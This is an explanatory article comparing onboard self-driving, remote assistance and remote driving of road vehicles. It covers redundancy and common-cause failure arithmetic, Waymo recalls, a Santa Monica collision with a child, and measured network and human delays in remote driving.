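# Self-driving and remotely driven vehicles: how their safety assurance and failures differ

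## Onboard driving, remote assistance and remote driving

Self-driving and remotely driven vehicles are cars, vans and trucks that travel on public roads with nobody at the wheel. In a self-driving vehicle, onboard computers steer and brake. In a remotely driven one, a person at a distant desk steers and brakes, watching video from the vehicle's cameras and sending commands over a mobile network. In most commercial robotaxis (taxis with no driver aboard), the computers drive, and staff in a control centre help when the computers cannot work out how to continue.

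All of these designs already share the streets of Las Vegas. *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) has footage from one day in September of several Zoox robotaxis, a car from the remote-driving company Vay, and a Waymo on test with a safety driver inside. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported on 2 December that Motional, which Hyundai owns, had joined them. The designs differ in which breakdowns can leave the vehicle without a driver. For example, a congested mobile mast is a nuisance to a car that drives itself, but it can cause an emergency in a remotely driven car by cutting off its driver.

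### The standard definitions

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known to engineers as J3016. Its central term, the "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, means everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the road, which includes recognising objects and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing the destination.

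An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. A car steered by a distant person is therefore still remotely driven, even if it has emergency braking. SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and an ADS begins at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the ADS must also be able to reach a stable stop without human help.

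A Level 4 system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive. An ODD might cover certain streets of one city, below a certain speed and in dry weather.

SAE International defines two terms for human involvement from a distance, which *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes in full. Remote assistance is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice to a driverless vehicle whose ADS has met a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. Remote driving is the real-time performance of "part or all" of the driving task, or of the fallback when the ADS stops driving. The standard allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, as long as they are not in the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls, but several other documents require the remote driver to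 be outside the vehicle.

The two definitions leave it unclear whether a person who draws a path around an obstacle is assisting or driving. Planning manoeuvres is part of the driving task, so that person could count as a remote driver, although the companies call this assistance. The dispute matters most when the advice is wrong.

### Where the person's input enters

Shi and colleagues divide the processing inside a self-driving vehicle into three stages: sense, plan and act. In the sense stage, a perception module works out where the vehicle is and what surrounds it, and a prediction module estimates where other road users will go. In the plan stage, one module selects a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, a second computes a collision-free path for it, and a third sets the speed at every point on that path. In the act stage, a controller follows the planned path and speeds by operating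 the steering, throttle and brakes. A human driver mentally goes through much the same stages.

They classify any form of remote operation by the stage at which the vehicle uses the person's input. If the vehicle uses it only at the sense or plan stage, the ADS is still driving and the person is a remote assistant. If the input goes to the controller or the actuators, the person is driving.

This test does not depend on what equipment the remote person uses. Shi and colleagues imagine a car that has stopped for a shadow, which its software has classified as an obstacle. A person at the control centre uses a steering wheel and pedals to "drive" straight over the shadow. If the vehicle's software treats this input only as confirmation that the thing ahead is harmless, and the ADS then drives on by itself, the person has provided assistance. An outsider cannot apply the test just by visiting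 the control centre, because it requires knowing how the vehicle's software works.

German law makes nearly the same distinction. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has provided for a "technical supervisor" of Level 4 vehicles, who may approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or suggest a different one. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone, so the supervisor is a remote assistant in Shi and colleagues' terms. Remote driving required a separate ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 and allows it for five years.

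### Roadworks in each design

Suppose roadworks close the lane ahead of a car on a two-lane street. Cones direct traffic across the solid centre line, and a worker waves vehicles through.

With onboard driving alone, the ADS perceives, decides and steers. Its sensors detect the cones, the perception module places them in a model of the street, and the prediction module estimates how the worker and the oncoming cars will move. The planning modules choose between passing and waiting, plan a path around the cones and set the speed. The controller turns the wheels. If the planning modules find no acceptable path, the car waits, and if waiting does not help, it ends the trip in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

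Remote assistance begins while the car is waiting. The ADS has detected the cones, but its planner rejects the only way around them because it crosses the solid line. The car sends a request and its video to the control centre. The sensors keep tracking the street while the remote assistant watches the video and interprets the worker's arm signal. The assistant decides that the car should pass, and either confirms this or marks a route with a few clicks. Before the car moves, the ADS checks the route against current sensor data. It then either computes a trajectory and steers along it, or declines the route.

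Shi and colleagues point out that when a remote assistant tells the ADS it can drive over ground where it had detected an object, the car may enter a place outside its ODD, where its own collision avoidance is no longer reliable. They argue that the assistant must then watch continuously, whereas inside the ODD watching is optional. A remote assistant can therefore take on one of a driver's duties without operating the controls.

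In remote driving, the person perceives, decides and steers. The remote driver sees the cones and the worker on monitors, judges the gap in the oncoming traffic and turns a wheel at the desk. The vehicle passes the steering command to its controller or directly to its steering. The driver sees the effect only after the command reaches the vehicle and new video comes back. The vehicle can still have some onboard protection, such as a speed limit near obstacles or an automatic stop when the link drops.

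Remote driving can be event-based or continuous. In event-based remote driving, an ADS drives the car up to roadworks, a remote driver takes it past them, and the ADS then resumes, so there are two handovers within a short stretch of road. In continuous remote driving, a person has driven remotely since the start of the trip with no ADS active, so the roadworks require no handover.

If the mobile signal fails while the cars are at the cones, the car that drives by itself carries on, the car waiting for advice keeps waiting or parks, and the remotely driven car is left without a driver.

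### Between advising and driving

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts published designs for splitting the work between the vehicle and a remote human into six groups. Three count as remote driving and three as remote assistance.

| Concept | What the person would do at the roadworks | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Turn a wheel and press pedals | Carries out the commands |
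| Shared control | Turn a wheel and press pedals | Detects obstacles and overrides a command that would lead to a collision |
| Trajectory guidance | Send a path together with its speeds | Follows the path without replanning |
| Waypoint guidance | Click points around the cones on a camera image or map | Plans its own trajectory along the points and makes the final decision |
| Interactive path planning | Pick one of several suggested paths | Computes the suggestions, refines the chosen one and drives it |
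| Correction of perception | Outline an object and mark the area as free or blocked | Does everything else |

Trajectory guidance counts as remote driving and waypoint guidance as remote assistance, but the two are similar. In both, the person may place points on a screen with a mouse, but with waypoint guidance the vehicle then does its own planning before it moves. In one form of trajectory guidance in the survey, the person sends segments a few metres long, and the vehicle stops at the end of each unless another has arrived. The vehicle therefore stops without any special emergency function if the link is lost, but the drive is jerky.

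Moving down the table, the methods are less sensitive to network delay but depend more on the vehicle's own systems working. Direct control can move a car whose perception software has failed completely. Waypoint guidance tolerates a slow network much better but needs working perception and trajectory planning on board, and correction of perception needs almost the whole ADS. Shared control looks promising because it needs only working perception and adds protection against collisions, but four of the six shared-control systems in the survey had run only in simulation.

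### Which company uses which design

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in the United States what their remote staff may do. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the specialists who support Aurora's driverless trucks can give information and advice but cannot drive them. Nuro and May Mobility gave similar answers. May Mobility's staff suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes, which comes close to interactive path planning.

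Waymo uses remote assistance. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, which is far too few to drive the fleet remotely. In its letter to the senator, Waymo wrote that the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. The letter also described a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo has one tool that is closer to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, nobody had used this tool outside training.

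Zoox, which Amazon owns, calls its remote assistants "TeleGuidance tacticians". They assess a scene or suggest a path, but the ADS keeps final control of the trajectory.

Tesla also relies on remote assistance and keeps remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can advise the car, change its waypoints or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. If all of that fails, they may take direct control at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla explains in its letter that this means a car in an awkward position need not wait there for someone to fetch it. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026. This strengthens Tesla's argument, because a police officer who finds a stranded Cybercab cannot get in and steer it.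 In October, NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, estimated that there were about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, counting Cybercabs and Model Ys together.

Remote driving is Vay's normal way of operating. Hans (2025), a study that Vay's safety department supported, describes remote drivers who directly control cars on the streets of Las Vegas. Of the companies discussed here, Vay comes closest to continuous remote driving.

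The letters date from February and March, and there is little evidence of what the companies have done since. The blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reviews the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. By late November, five Tesla reports described a remote operator driving at the time of the crash, while none of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 did. This fits what the companies told the senator, but crash reports can't reveal remote driving that didn't involve a crash. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so nobody outside Tesla can check how rarely it uses remote driving as a last resort.

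### Words for what goes wrong

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, failures, hazards and risk. A fault is a defect in a part or in code, such as a cracked joint in a camera's wiring. A failure is the loss of function that may follow, such as the camera's picture going black. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, such as the car moving with no view ahead. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity, so losing the picture carries much less risk in a car park than on a motorway.

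A hazard can also arise when every part works. At the roadworks nothing had broken, but the planner could not produce an acceptable response to a solid line and a person waving. Engineers call a design gap like this a functional insufficiency if it leads to danger, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers it.

Three more terms describe what a system does after a fault. A fail-safe system stops working but stays safe. A fail-degraded system keeps working at reduced performance. A fail-operational system keeps its full function.

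Much machinery only needs to be fail-safe, because switching it off makes it harmless. But switching off the steering and brakes of a car at speed is dangerous. To reach the shoulder, both self-driving and remotely driven cars need power, some view of the road and a working way to steer for the seconds after a fault.

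## How onboard systems tolerate faults

The driver of an ordinary car can compensate for many faults, for example by turning the wheel harder when the power steering fails or using the handbrake when the brakes fail. A car with nobody in the driver's seat, including a remotely driven one, needs backup systems for steering and braking, and a way to detect when the main ones have failed.

### Spare parts and overlapping sensors

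Waymo publishes a list of the backups on its cars. The steering has a second motor with its own controller and power supply, and a second braking system can stop the car without the first. The critical driving systems have independent power sources, so one blown circuit does not disable them. Two inertial units, which track the car's motion by measuring its accelerations and turns, check each other, and either can take over from the other. A safety report from when the company mainly ran Chrysler minivans (Waymo, 2020) also describes two separate data buses, the shared cables that carry commands to the steering and brakes, so a single bad connector cannot cut the computers off from those systems.

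A part that fails safely may not be enough. A heavy truck's air brakes fail safely by clamping on, but this would stop the truck wherever it happened to be. Automotive Fleet reported that the driverless trucks Daimler was developing for Waymo also had two electronic brake controllers. If one fails, the other keeps full braking under control so that the truck can finish its manoeuvre.

Waymo's cars use different kinds of sensors to cover the same area. Cameras read colours and signs. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does it with radio waves, which get through rain and fog better. According to Waymo (2026), lidar and radar maintain the car's perception when something limits a camera's view. Low sun that dazzles one camera would probably dazzle a second one beside it, but it doesn't affect radar. Using different sensors also makes it harder for an attacker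 to deceive the car.

Lidar and radar can only partly replace cameras, because neither can tell a red traffic light from a green one. A car that has lost its forward cameras may still be able to avoid a parked van while pulling over to the kerb, but it should not continue its journey.

### When the main computer fails

Consider one of Waymo's Jaguar I-PACEs, driving itself down a city street at 30 mph when a component in its main computer burns out.

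The secondary computer is already running when the main one fails, because at 30 mph the car covers 13 metres every second and cannot wait for a computer to start up. Waymo says the system runs thousands of checks for faults every second. It does not describe them, but a common method is for the main computer to send a short signal at fixed intervals and for the backup to treat a run of missing signals as a failure. This method easily detects a computer that has stopped running, but one that is still running and producing wrong outputs is much harder to detect.

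The secondary computer takes control of the steering and brakes once it has detected the failure. The car travels 1.3 metres in every tenth of a second without commands, and during that time it can at best hold its last course.

The secondary computer then has to choose where to stop. According to Waymo, the response depends on the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure, and the car may pull over or simply stop. Waymo (2016) describes an early version of the backup that only monitored the main computer and stopped the car if necessary. Even that version could avoid stopping in the middle of an intersection, so it must have had some information of its own about where the car was.

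While the car slows down, a separate collision-avoidance system watches the road ahead and behind, and can brake for a pedestrian or another vehicle. The trip ends when the car reaches a minimal risk condition. None of the steps up to this point require the mobile network. Waymo's staff can then talk to the passengers and send someone to collect the car.

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a newer computer with two "independent engines" that normally share the driving as one unit. If one has a fault, the other takes over. Waymo does not say whether the remaining engine can complete the trip or only pull over. The computer is fail-operational if that engine can do everything the pair did, fail-degraded if it can still drive the car but only more slowly, and fail-safe if it can only bring the car to a safe stop.

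The I-PACE gives up the trip and stops, an arrangement that is also fail-safe if the car stops somewhere safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a minimal risk condition can still be too dangerous to count as a safe state.

All these descriptions of Waymo's backups come from the company, and none includes a failure rate or data on how often a takeover has succeeded on the road.

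### The arithmetic of redundancy

The case for a second channel rests on multiplication. Suppose that a computer has a probability of 0.0001 of failing in any hour, or once in 10,000 hours on average. If a second computer fails just as often, and for entirely unrelated reasons, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or once in 100 million hours.

However, two computers in the same car are never fully independent. They may share a cooling system, contain chips from the same faulty batch, or sit together in the boot, where one collision could damage both. Waymo, for example, cools its computer through the vehicle's liquid cooling system. It does not say whether both halves of the computer depend on the same coolant loop, but if they do, one leak could overheat both.

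Reliability engineers often estimate the effect of such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable every channel at once. With a beta of 2%, the probability of losing both computers in an hour is

(0.02 × 0.0001) + (0.98 × 0.0001)² ≈ 0.000002.

The first term represents failures with a shared cause, and the second represents coincidental failures. The result is about 200 times worse than the figure for independent computers, almost entirely because of shared causes. Beta would have to fall to about 0.01% before coincidental failures mattered as much.

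The difference is easier to see across a fleet. Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*. The table below assumes each vehicle drives ten hours a day. The failure rates are invented and are not estimates of Waymo's real ones.

| Design | Chance of losing every channel in an hour | How often this happens in the fleet |
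|---|---|---|
| One computer | 0.0001 | Four times a day |
| Two, fully independent | 0.00000001 | Once in 7 years |
| Two, with a beta of 2% | 0.000002 | Once in 12 days |
| Three, with a beta of 2% | 0.000002 | Once in 12 days |
| Two, fully independent, but with a backup that staff test only every 1,000 hours | 0.000005 | Once in 5 days |

Adding a third computer of the same kind makes almost no difference, because the causes that disable the first two together disable it too. The money is better spent on making the channels less alike, for example by putting them in different parts of the car or buying them from different suppliers.

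The last row shows why the car has to monitor itself. If the backup goes unchecked for 1,000 hours, there is on average about a 5% chance that it has already failed when the main computer fails. That is a larger risk than common-cause failures. Continuous checks remove most of it, although they can miss a fault that only appears when the backup is driving.

Stopping promptly also helps. If the car stops within a minute of the first failure, the chance of losing both computers to independent failures falls to about 3 in 10 billion per hour of driving, because the second failure would have to happen within that minute. Stopping promptly does not prevent failures from shared causes, which disable both computers together.

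If a car keeps driving after losing one of its two channels, its chance of losing all control returns to 0.0001 an hour, 50 times the figure for the pair with a beta of 2%. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that the European and American rules they reviewed do not specify how to handle such partial failures, for example when a car has lost the backup for its internal power supply.

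### When every part works

These calculations apply to random hardware faults. Engineers can estimate how often a solder joint will crack, though not when, and the spare will usually crack at some other time. Functional insufficiencies, in which nothing has broken, don't follow this pattern. The perception module may mistake a person in a costume for a signpost, the prediction module may expect a cyclist to wait when the cyclist is about to pull out, or the planner may encounter a scene that its designers never considered. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

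Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated vehicle may need to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Only three are faults in the vehicle's own hardware, software or power supply. Most of the others are road conditions, such as flash ice, fog banks and temporary roadworks, or situations that the designers did not consider or thought too unlikely to matter. Backup components would address very few of these reasons, though the list doesn't show how often each one occurs.

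A second copy of the same software does not help with a functional insufficiency, because it computes the same answer from the same sensor data. In the beta-factor model, beta is then close to 100%, and the pair fails about as often as a single copy.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to an automated driving system that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report mentions no broken part. Each car had its own sensors and computers, but they all ran the same kind of driving software and made the same error. A backup computer running that software would presumably have made it too, and a single software defect can affect a whole fleet for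 the same reason.

More sensors would not necessarily have helped either. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, in which a Waymo on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, then slow down but not stop. The error was in the car's response to the water it had detected. The Next Web similarly noted that Waymo's new sensor-processing chip cannot correct a bad decision made later in the process.

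Repairs to a functional insufficiency are also harder to verify than repairs to hardware. A mechanic can replace a cracked part and test the new one, but new software may pass every test and still fail in a slightly different scene. In April, six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures. The Bay Area events followed a month later. Waymo also updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were slowing or stopping for school buses with flashing red lights and then passing them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it was complete.

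A second channel that works differently from the main system can help. Waymo's separate collision-avoidance system, for example, can brake for an object that the main system has missed. But a system designed only to avoid collisions might not brake in an empty lane behind a row of cones, because there is nothing to hit until the car is close to a worker or a machine.

Another approach is to keep the car out of situations it cannot handle. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), a filing with the California regulator that licenses its taxi service, states that the ADS tends to drive more slowly as fog thickens, and that the company does not allow driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. A car that finds itself outside its limits should be able to reach a minimal risk condition. This approach works for hazards that the designers listed and the car can detect, but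 much less well for hazards that nobody listed.

A person at a control centre interprets a scene very differently from the software, and would probably recognise a row of cones at once. Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone problem includes more scope for remote assistance after a car has entered such a zone. But a remote assistant usually sees a scene only after the car has requested help, and a car that has failed to recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request. A remote driver watches the road constantly and does not depend on a request, which is an advantage of remote driving as long as there is enough time for a person to react.

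### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo I-PACE was driving itself at 17 mph on a street beside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road in front of that vehicle, from behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

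Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at impact as under 6 mph and says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

Suppose that a remote driver had been driving instead. Assume a round-trip delay of 0.2 seconds, for the video to reach the desk and the braking command to come back, and a reaction time of one second. At 17 mph a car travels 7.6 metres per second, so it would have covered

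7.6 × (0.2 + 1.0) ≈ 9.1 metres

before the brakes came on. By comparison, a car that brakes hard, losing 7 metres per second of speed every second, needs only 3.6 metres and 0.7 seconds to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph.

Waymo's two impact speeds, 6 mph for the ADS and 14 mph for the modelled human, allow another comparison that does not depend on a guess about reaction time. If both brake equally hard, the human brakes for only the last 1.3 metres, against 3.6 metres for the ADS. At 17 mph, the car covers the extra distance in 0.3 seconds, so starting to brake 0.3 seconds later is enough to account for the difference in impact speed. The car covers the last 1.3 metres in less than 0.2 seconds at 17 mph, so with a link delay of 0.2 seconds, the same attentive person driving remotely would have hit the girl before the brakes came on, at the full 17 mph.

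This calculation relies on Waymo's figures and treats the point of impact as fixed, although the girl was moving, so a car arriving sooner would have reached her in a slightly different place. A remotely driven car with automatic emergency braking might have done much better, but an onboard computer would have been braking rather than the remote driver.

A Waymo remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. A fraction of a second's delay makes no difference to either task.

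The car had set its speed before the girl appeared, so that speed matters as well as the braking. NHTSA opened an inquiry five days after the collision. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the inquiry concerns whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

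Small differences in speed matter here because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15², or 225. By Waymo's figures, a car that began braking at the same place from 15 mph would have stopped just short of the girl. This does not establish what speed was appropriate or what caused the collision. If investigators concluded that the car should have been going more slowly, the problem would be a functional insufficiency, which a spare computer with the same software would not have corrected.

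NTSB had not published a final report by early December 2026. Claims Journal mentioned NHTSA's inquiry in November without reporting an outcome.

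## The radio link: delay and loss of connection

The imaginary remote driver in Santa Monica had a round-trip delay of 0.2 seconds, and real systems can be much slower. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of about 0.5 seconds, or 500 milliseconds (ms), on a research car in Luxembourg. At 17 mph, a car travels 3.8 metres in that time, and it travels further while the driver reacts.

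### Where the half-second goes

Provost and colleagues attached motion sensors to the steering wheels at the remote desk and in the car. When the car's wheel began to turn, a small light came on in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the desk's monitor recorded when the light appeared on screen. The measured delay therefore runs from the driver's hands to the car's steering and back to the driver's screen. They took more than 100 measurements on each of two commercial networks, 4G and 5G.

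The table lists their average delays over 5G in the order they would occur as a remote driver responds to something on the road. The driver's reaction time is an assumption, because the experiment did not include one.

| Stage | Delay | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The camera captures a picture and passes it to the car's computer | 120 ms | 1.7 m |
| The computer prepares and compresses the video | 39 ms | 0.5 m |
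| The network carries the video to the desk (uplink) | 15 ms | 0.2 m |
| The desk's computer decodes the video | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
| The monitor shows it | 8 ms | 0.1 m |
| The driver reacts | 1,000 ms (assumed) | 13.9 m |
| The desk reads the steering wheel and prepares a command | 15 ms | 0.2 m |
| The network carries the command to the car (downlink) | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
| The car's computer processes the command | 10 ms | 0.1 m |
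| The steering moves | 270 ms | 3.8 m |

The network accounts for only 25 ms of the 500 ms delay. The camera and the steering account for nearly 400 ms, so a faster network would barely reduce this car's total delay. Switching from 4G to 5G reduced the median total delay from 516 to 498 ms.

The two largest figures, for the camera and the steering, are also the least certain, because Provost and colleagues could not measure these delays directly and instead subtracted everything else from the totals. The car was parked throughout, and it was an ordinary Kia Soul steered through an added control kit. A car built for remote driving might steer much faster, and brakes may respond at a different speed from steering. The camera-to-screen delay looks more typical. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that this delay was mostly 150 to 160 ms in tests in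 Modena, plus 18 to 20 ms for a 5G link.

A delay of 0.3 seconds is 4.2 metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving.

### Averages and bad moments

An average delay doesn't show the longest delays, which matter most. Jitter is the variation in delay from one packet of data to the next, and the worst case is the longest delay the system must withstand. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) tested the same Kia a year earlier. The camera-to-screen delay averaged 202 ms, but some readings were over 300 ms. The round trip for a command and its acknowledgement averaged 47 ms, with peaks of 80 to 120 ms. The car's steering sometimes lagged behind the remote driver's wheel by up to 750 ms, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres. Testouri and colleagues considered the car safe to drive remotely only below 20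 km/h.

These tests involved a single car. Delay can grow when many cars send video at once, because mobile operators build their networks mainly for downloads, while a remotely driven car mostly uploads. *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles* (Minnesota Transportation Research, 2024) makes the same point about the commercial 5G networks used for driving tests in Minneapolis.

*5G Network Architecture and Configuration Choices to Support Teleoperated Driving at Scale* (Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, 2024) models the problem for a stretch of motorway, using limits from the 5G Automotive Association, an industry body. Under these limits, 99% of video packets must get from the scene to the driver's screen within 100 ms, and 99.999% of command packets must begin to take effect within 20 ms. Provost and colleagues' car would miss the first limit, since its video took about 190 ms.

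In one case in the model, with four remotely driven vehicles per square kilometre, the cameras and computers used 80 of the 100 ms allowed. Only 21.6% of the video packets arrived in time when the control centre was connected over the public internet, compared with 97.8% when its servers were inside the mobile operator's own network. The difference is so large partly because the limit is sharp. The internet connection added only about 20 ms to the slowest packets, but only 20 ms were left, and a packet that arrives after 101 ms counts as a failure even though no driver would notice the difference between 99 and 101 ms.

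Adding vehicles made the video worse in every version of the network. The vehicles competed for the radio channel, so their pictures waited longer to be sent, and a vehicle discarded a waiting picture whenever it had a newer one. The remote driver would then see older pictures and fewer of them per second.

### How people drive with a delay

A remote driver who turns the wheel and sees no response tends to turn it further. By the time the video shows the turn, the car has turned too much and the driver has to correct it, again with a delay. Experiments mostly find these larger and more frequent steering movements, along with slower driving.

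*Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes the design and results of the best-known experiment, which dates from 2019. In a simulator, 28 people drove a slalom around pylons, followed a winding road and parked between other cars. They did each task with added round-trip delays of 0, 300 and 600 ms, half in each direction. The simulator itself contributed another 67 ms.

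In the slalom, median speed fell from 20 km/h with no added delay to 18 km/h at 300 ms and 15 km/h at 600 ms. The largest steering angle rose from 24 to 28 and then to 35 degrees, apparently the wheels' limit. At 600 ms drivers also left their lane significantly more often, although the median driver spent only 3% of the course outside it. On the winding road, drivers braked much harder with either delay than with none, and hardest at 300 ms. Delay made no significant difference in parking, which was done at about 4 km/h.

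Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 ms is good enough for skilled and trained remote drivers. That is partly a guess, because the participants were ordinary licence holders who had had one practice drive. People who drive remotely every day might cope with longer delays. The experiment also included one drive in which the delay varied, but it was on a different road, so the results can't show whether a varying delay is worse than a constant one.

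Newer work extends the range of delays tested without finding a clear threshold. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) tested 25 people in a simulator with a built-in round-trip delay of 413 ms, more than Neumeier's middle condition. It added 100 or 300 ms and also varied the video quality. With the longer delay, drivers reversed the steering wheel significantly more often, but their speed did not change significantly. The crash rate was 2.29 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data fit anything from a drop of about a third to a more than sevenfold increase. There were too few crashes to detect a moderate rise in risk. The study also had no condition close to zero delay, so it can't show how much harm the first 413 ms did.

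Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also report that heart rate rose with delay, which they interpret as early evidence of overload. However, their results table shows the time between heartbeats increasing too, which would mean a slower heart rate, so the two results can't both be correct. The steering result is safer to rely on.

Tests with real vehicles are smaller. In *Operating in the Unknown*, 18 people drove a remote vehicle around a track with 0, 140 or 340 ms of added delay, without knowing how much had been added. They adapted their driving as much as people in earlier experiments who knew the delay. This is encouraging for services where the delay changes during a trip, though the tasks were exercises such as slalom and precision parking, with no traffic.

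A delay can cause problems even at low speed. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes lane changes on a road with a sideways slope of 5 degrees. A driver without steering assistance, travelling at 1.2 metres per second (walking pace) with a delay of 500 ms, ended up with a wheel 15 cm over the lane border. This is an average of only three trials, but 15 cm can matter beside a kerb or a parked car.

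### What the robotaxi companies reported

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the one-way delays that companies reported for the link between their vehicles and their remote staff.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back | – |
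| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

The senator's office compares these one-way figures with research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and cites the 2019 experiment. But in that experiment, driving first got worse at a round-trip delay of 300 ms, or 150 ms each way. If both directions are equally slow, the round trip would be 380 ms for Motional and 500 ms for Waymo from overseas. The comparison would therefore make the delays look better than they are if these companies' staff were steering the cars.

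Most remote assistants do not steer, and a car that has stopped to request advice does not move during the delay. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 1.4 metres in 250 ms, but the automated driving system (ADS) should detect this when it checks the route. A delayed image matters more when the ADS cannot interpret the scene, for example if a road worker has just turned a sign from "go" to "stop". Even then, the assistant probably spends several seconds looking and deciding, so another tenth of a second adds little.

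The time a car waits for a person to respond may matter more than the network delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the companies how long a person takes to begin interacting after the vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to act after the person's input. The published one-way figures give neither time. If an assistant takes ten seconds to respond, moving the work from the Philippines to the United States shortens the wait by about 1%.

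Waymo told the senator that distance matters less than network infrastructure. Neumeier's drives through Germany give this some support over short distances. A server in Frankfurt, 270 km away on average, had a shorter round-trip time than one in Munich, at 119 km. Across the Pacific, distance matters more. Light takes about 60 ms to travel 12,000 km through optical fibre, so better equipment could remove at most about 40 ms of the extra 100 ms for Waymo's overseas staff.

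The most useful latency figures, those for Tesla and Vay, are missing. Tesla, whose staff may drive remotely, gave none, and Vay, where latency matters most, was not one of the companies that received a letter. With the half-second delay that Provost and colleagues measured, a Tesla at 10 mph would travel 2.2 metres before its remote driver saw the effect of a command.

### How often the link fails

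A delay leaves the remote driver in control, if clumsily. A lost connection leaves nobody in control.

Suppose a link works 99.9% of the time. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so it is down for

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 seconds an hour.

If each loss lasts two seconds, there are 1.8 losses an hour. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres during each one.

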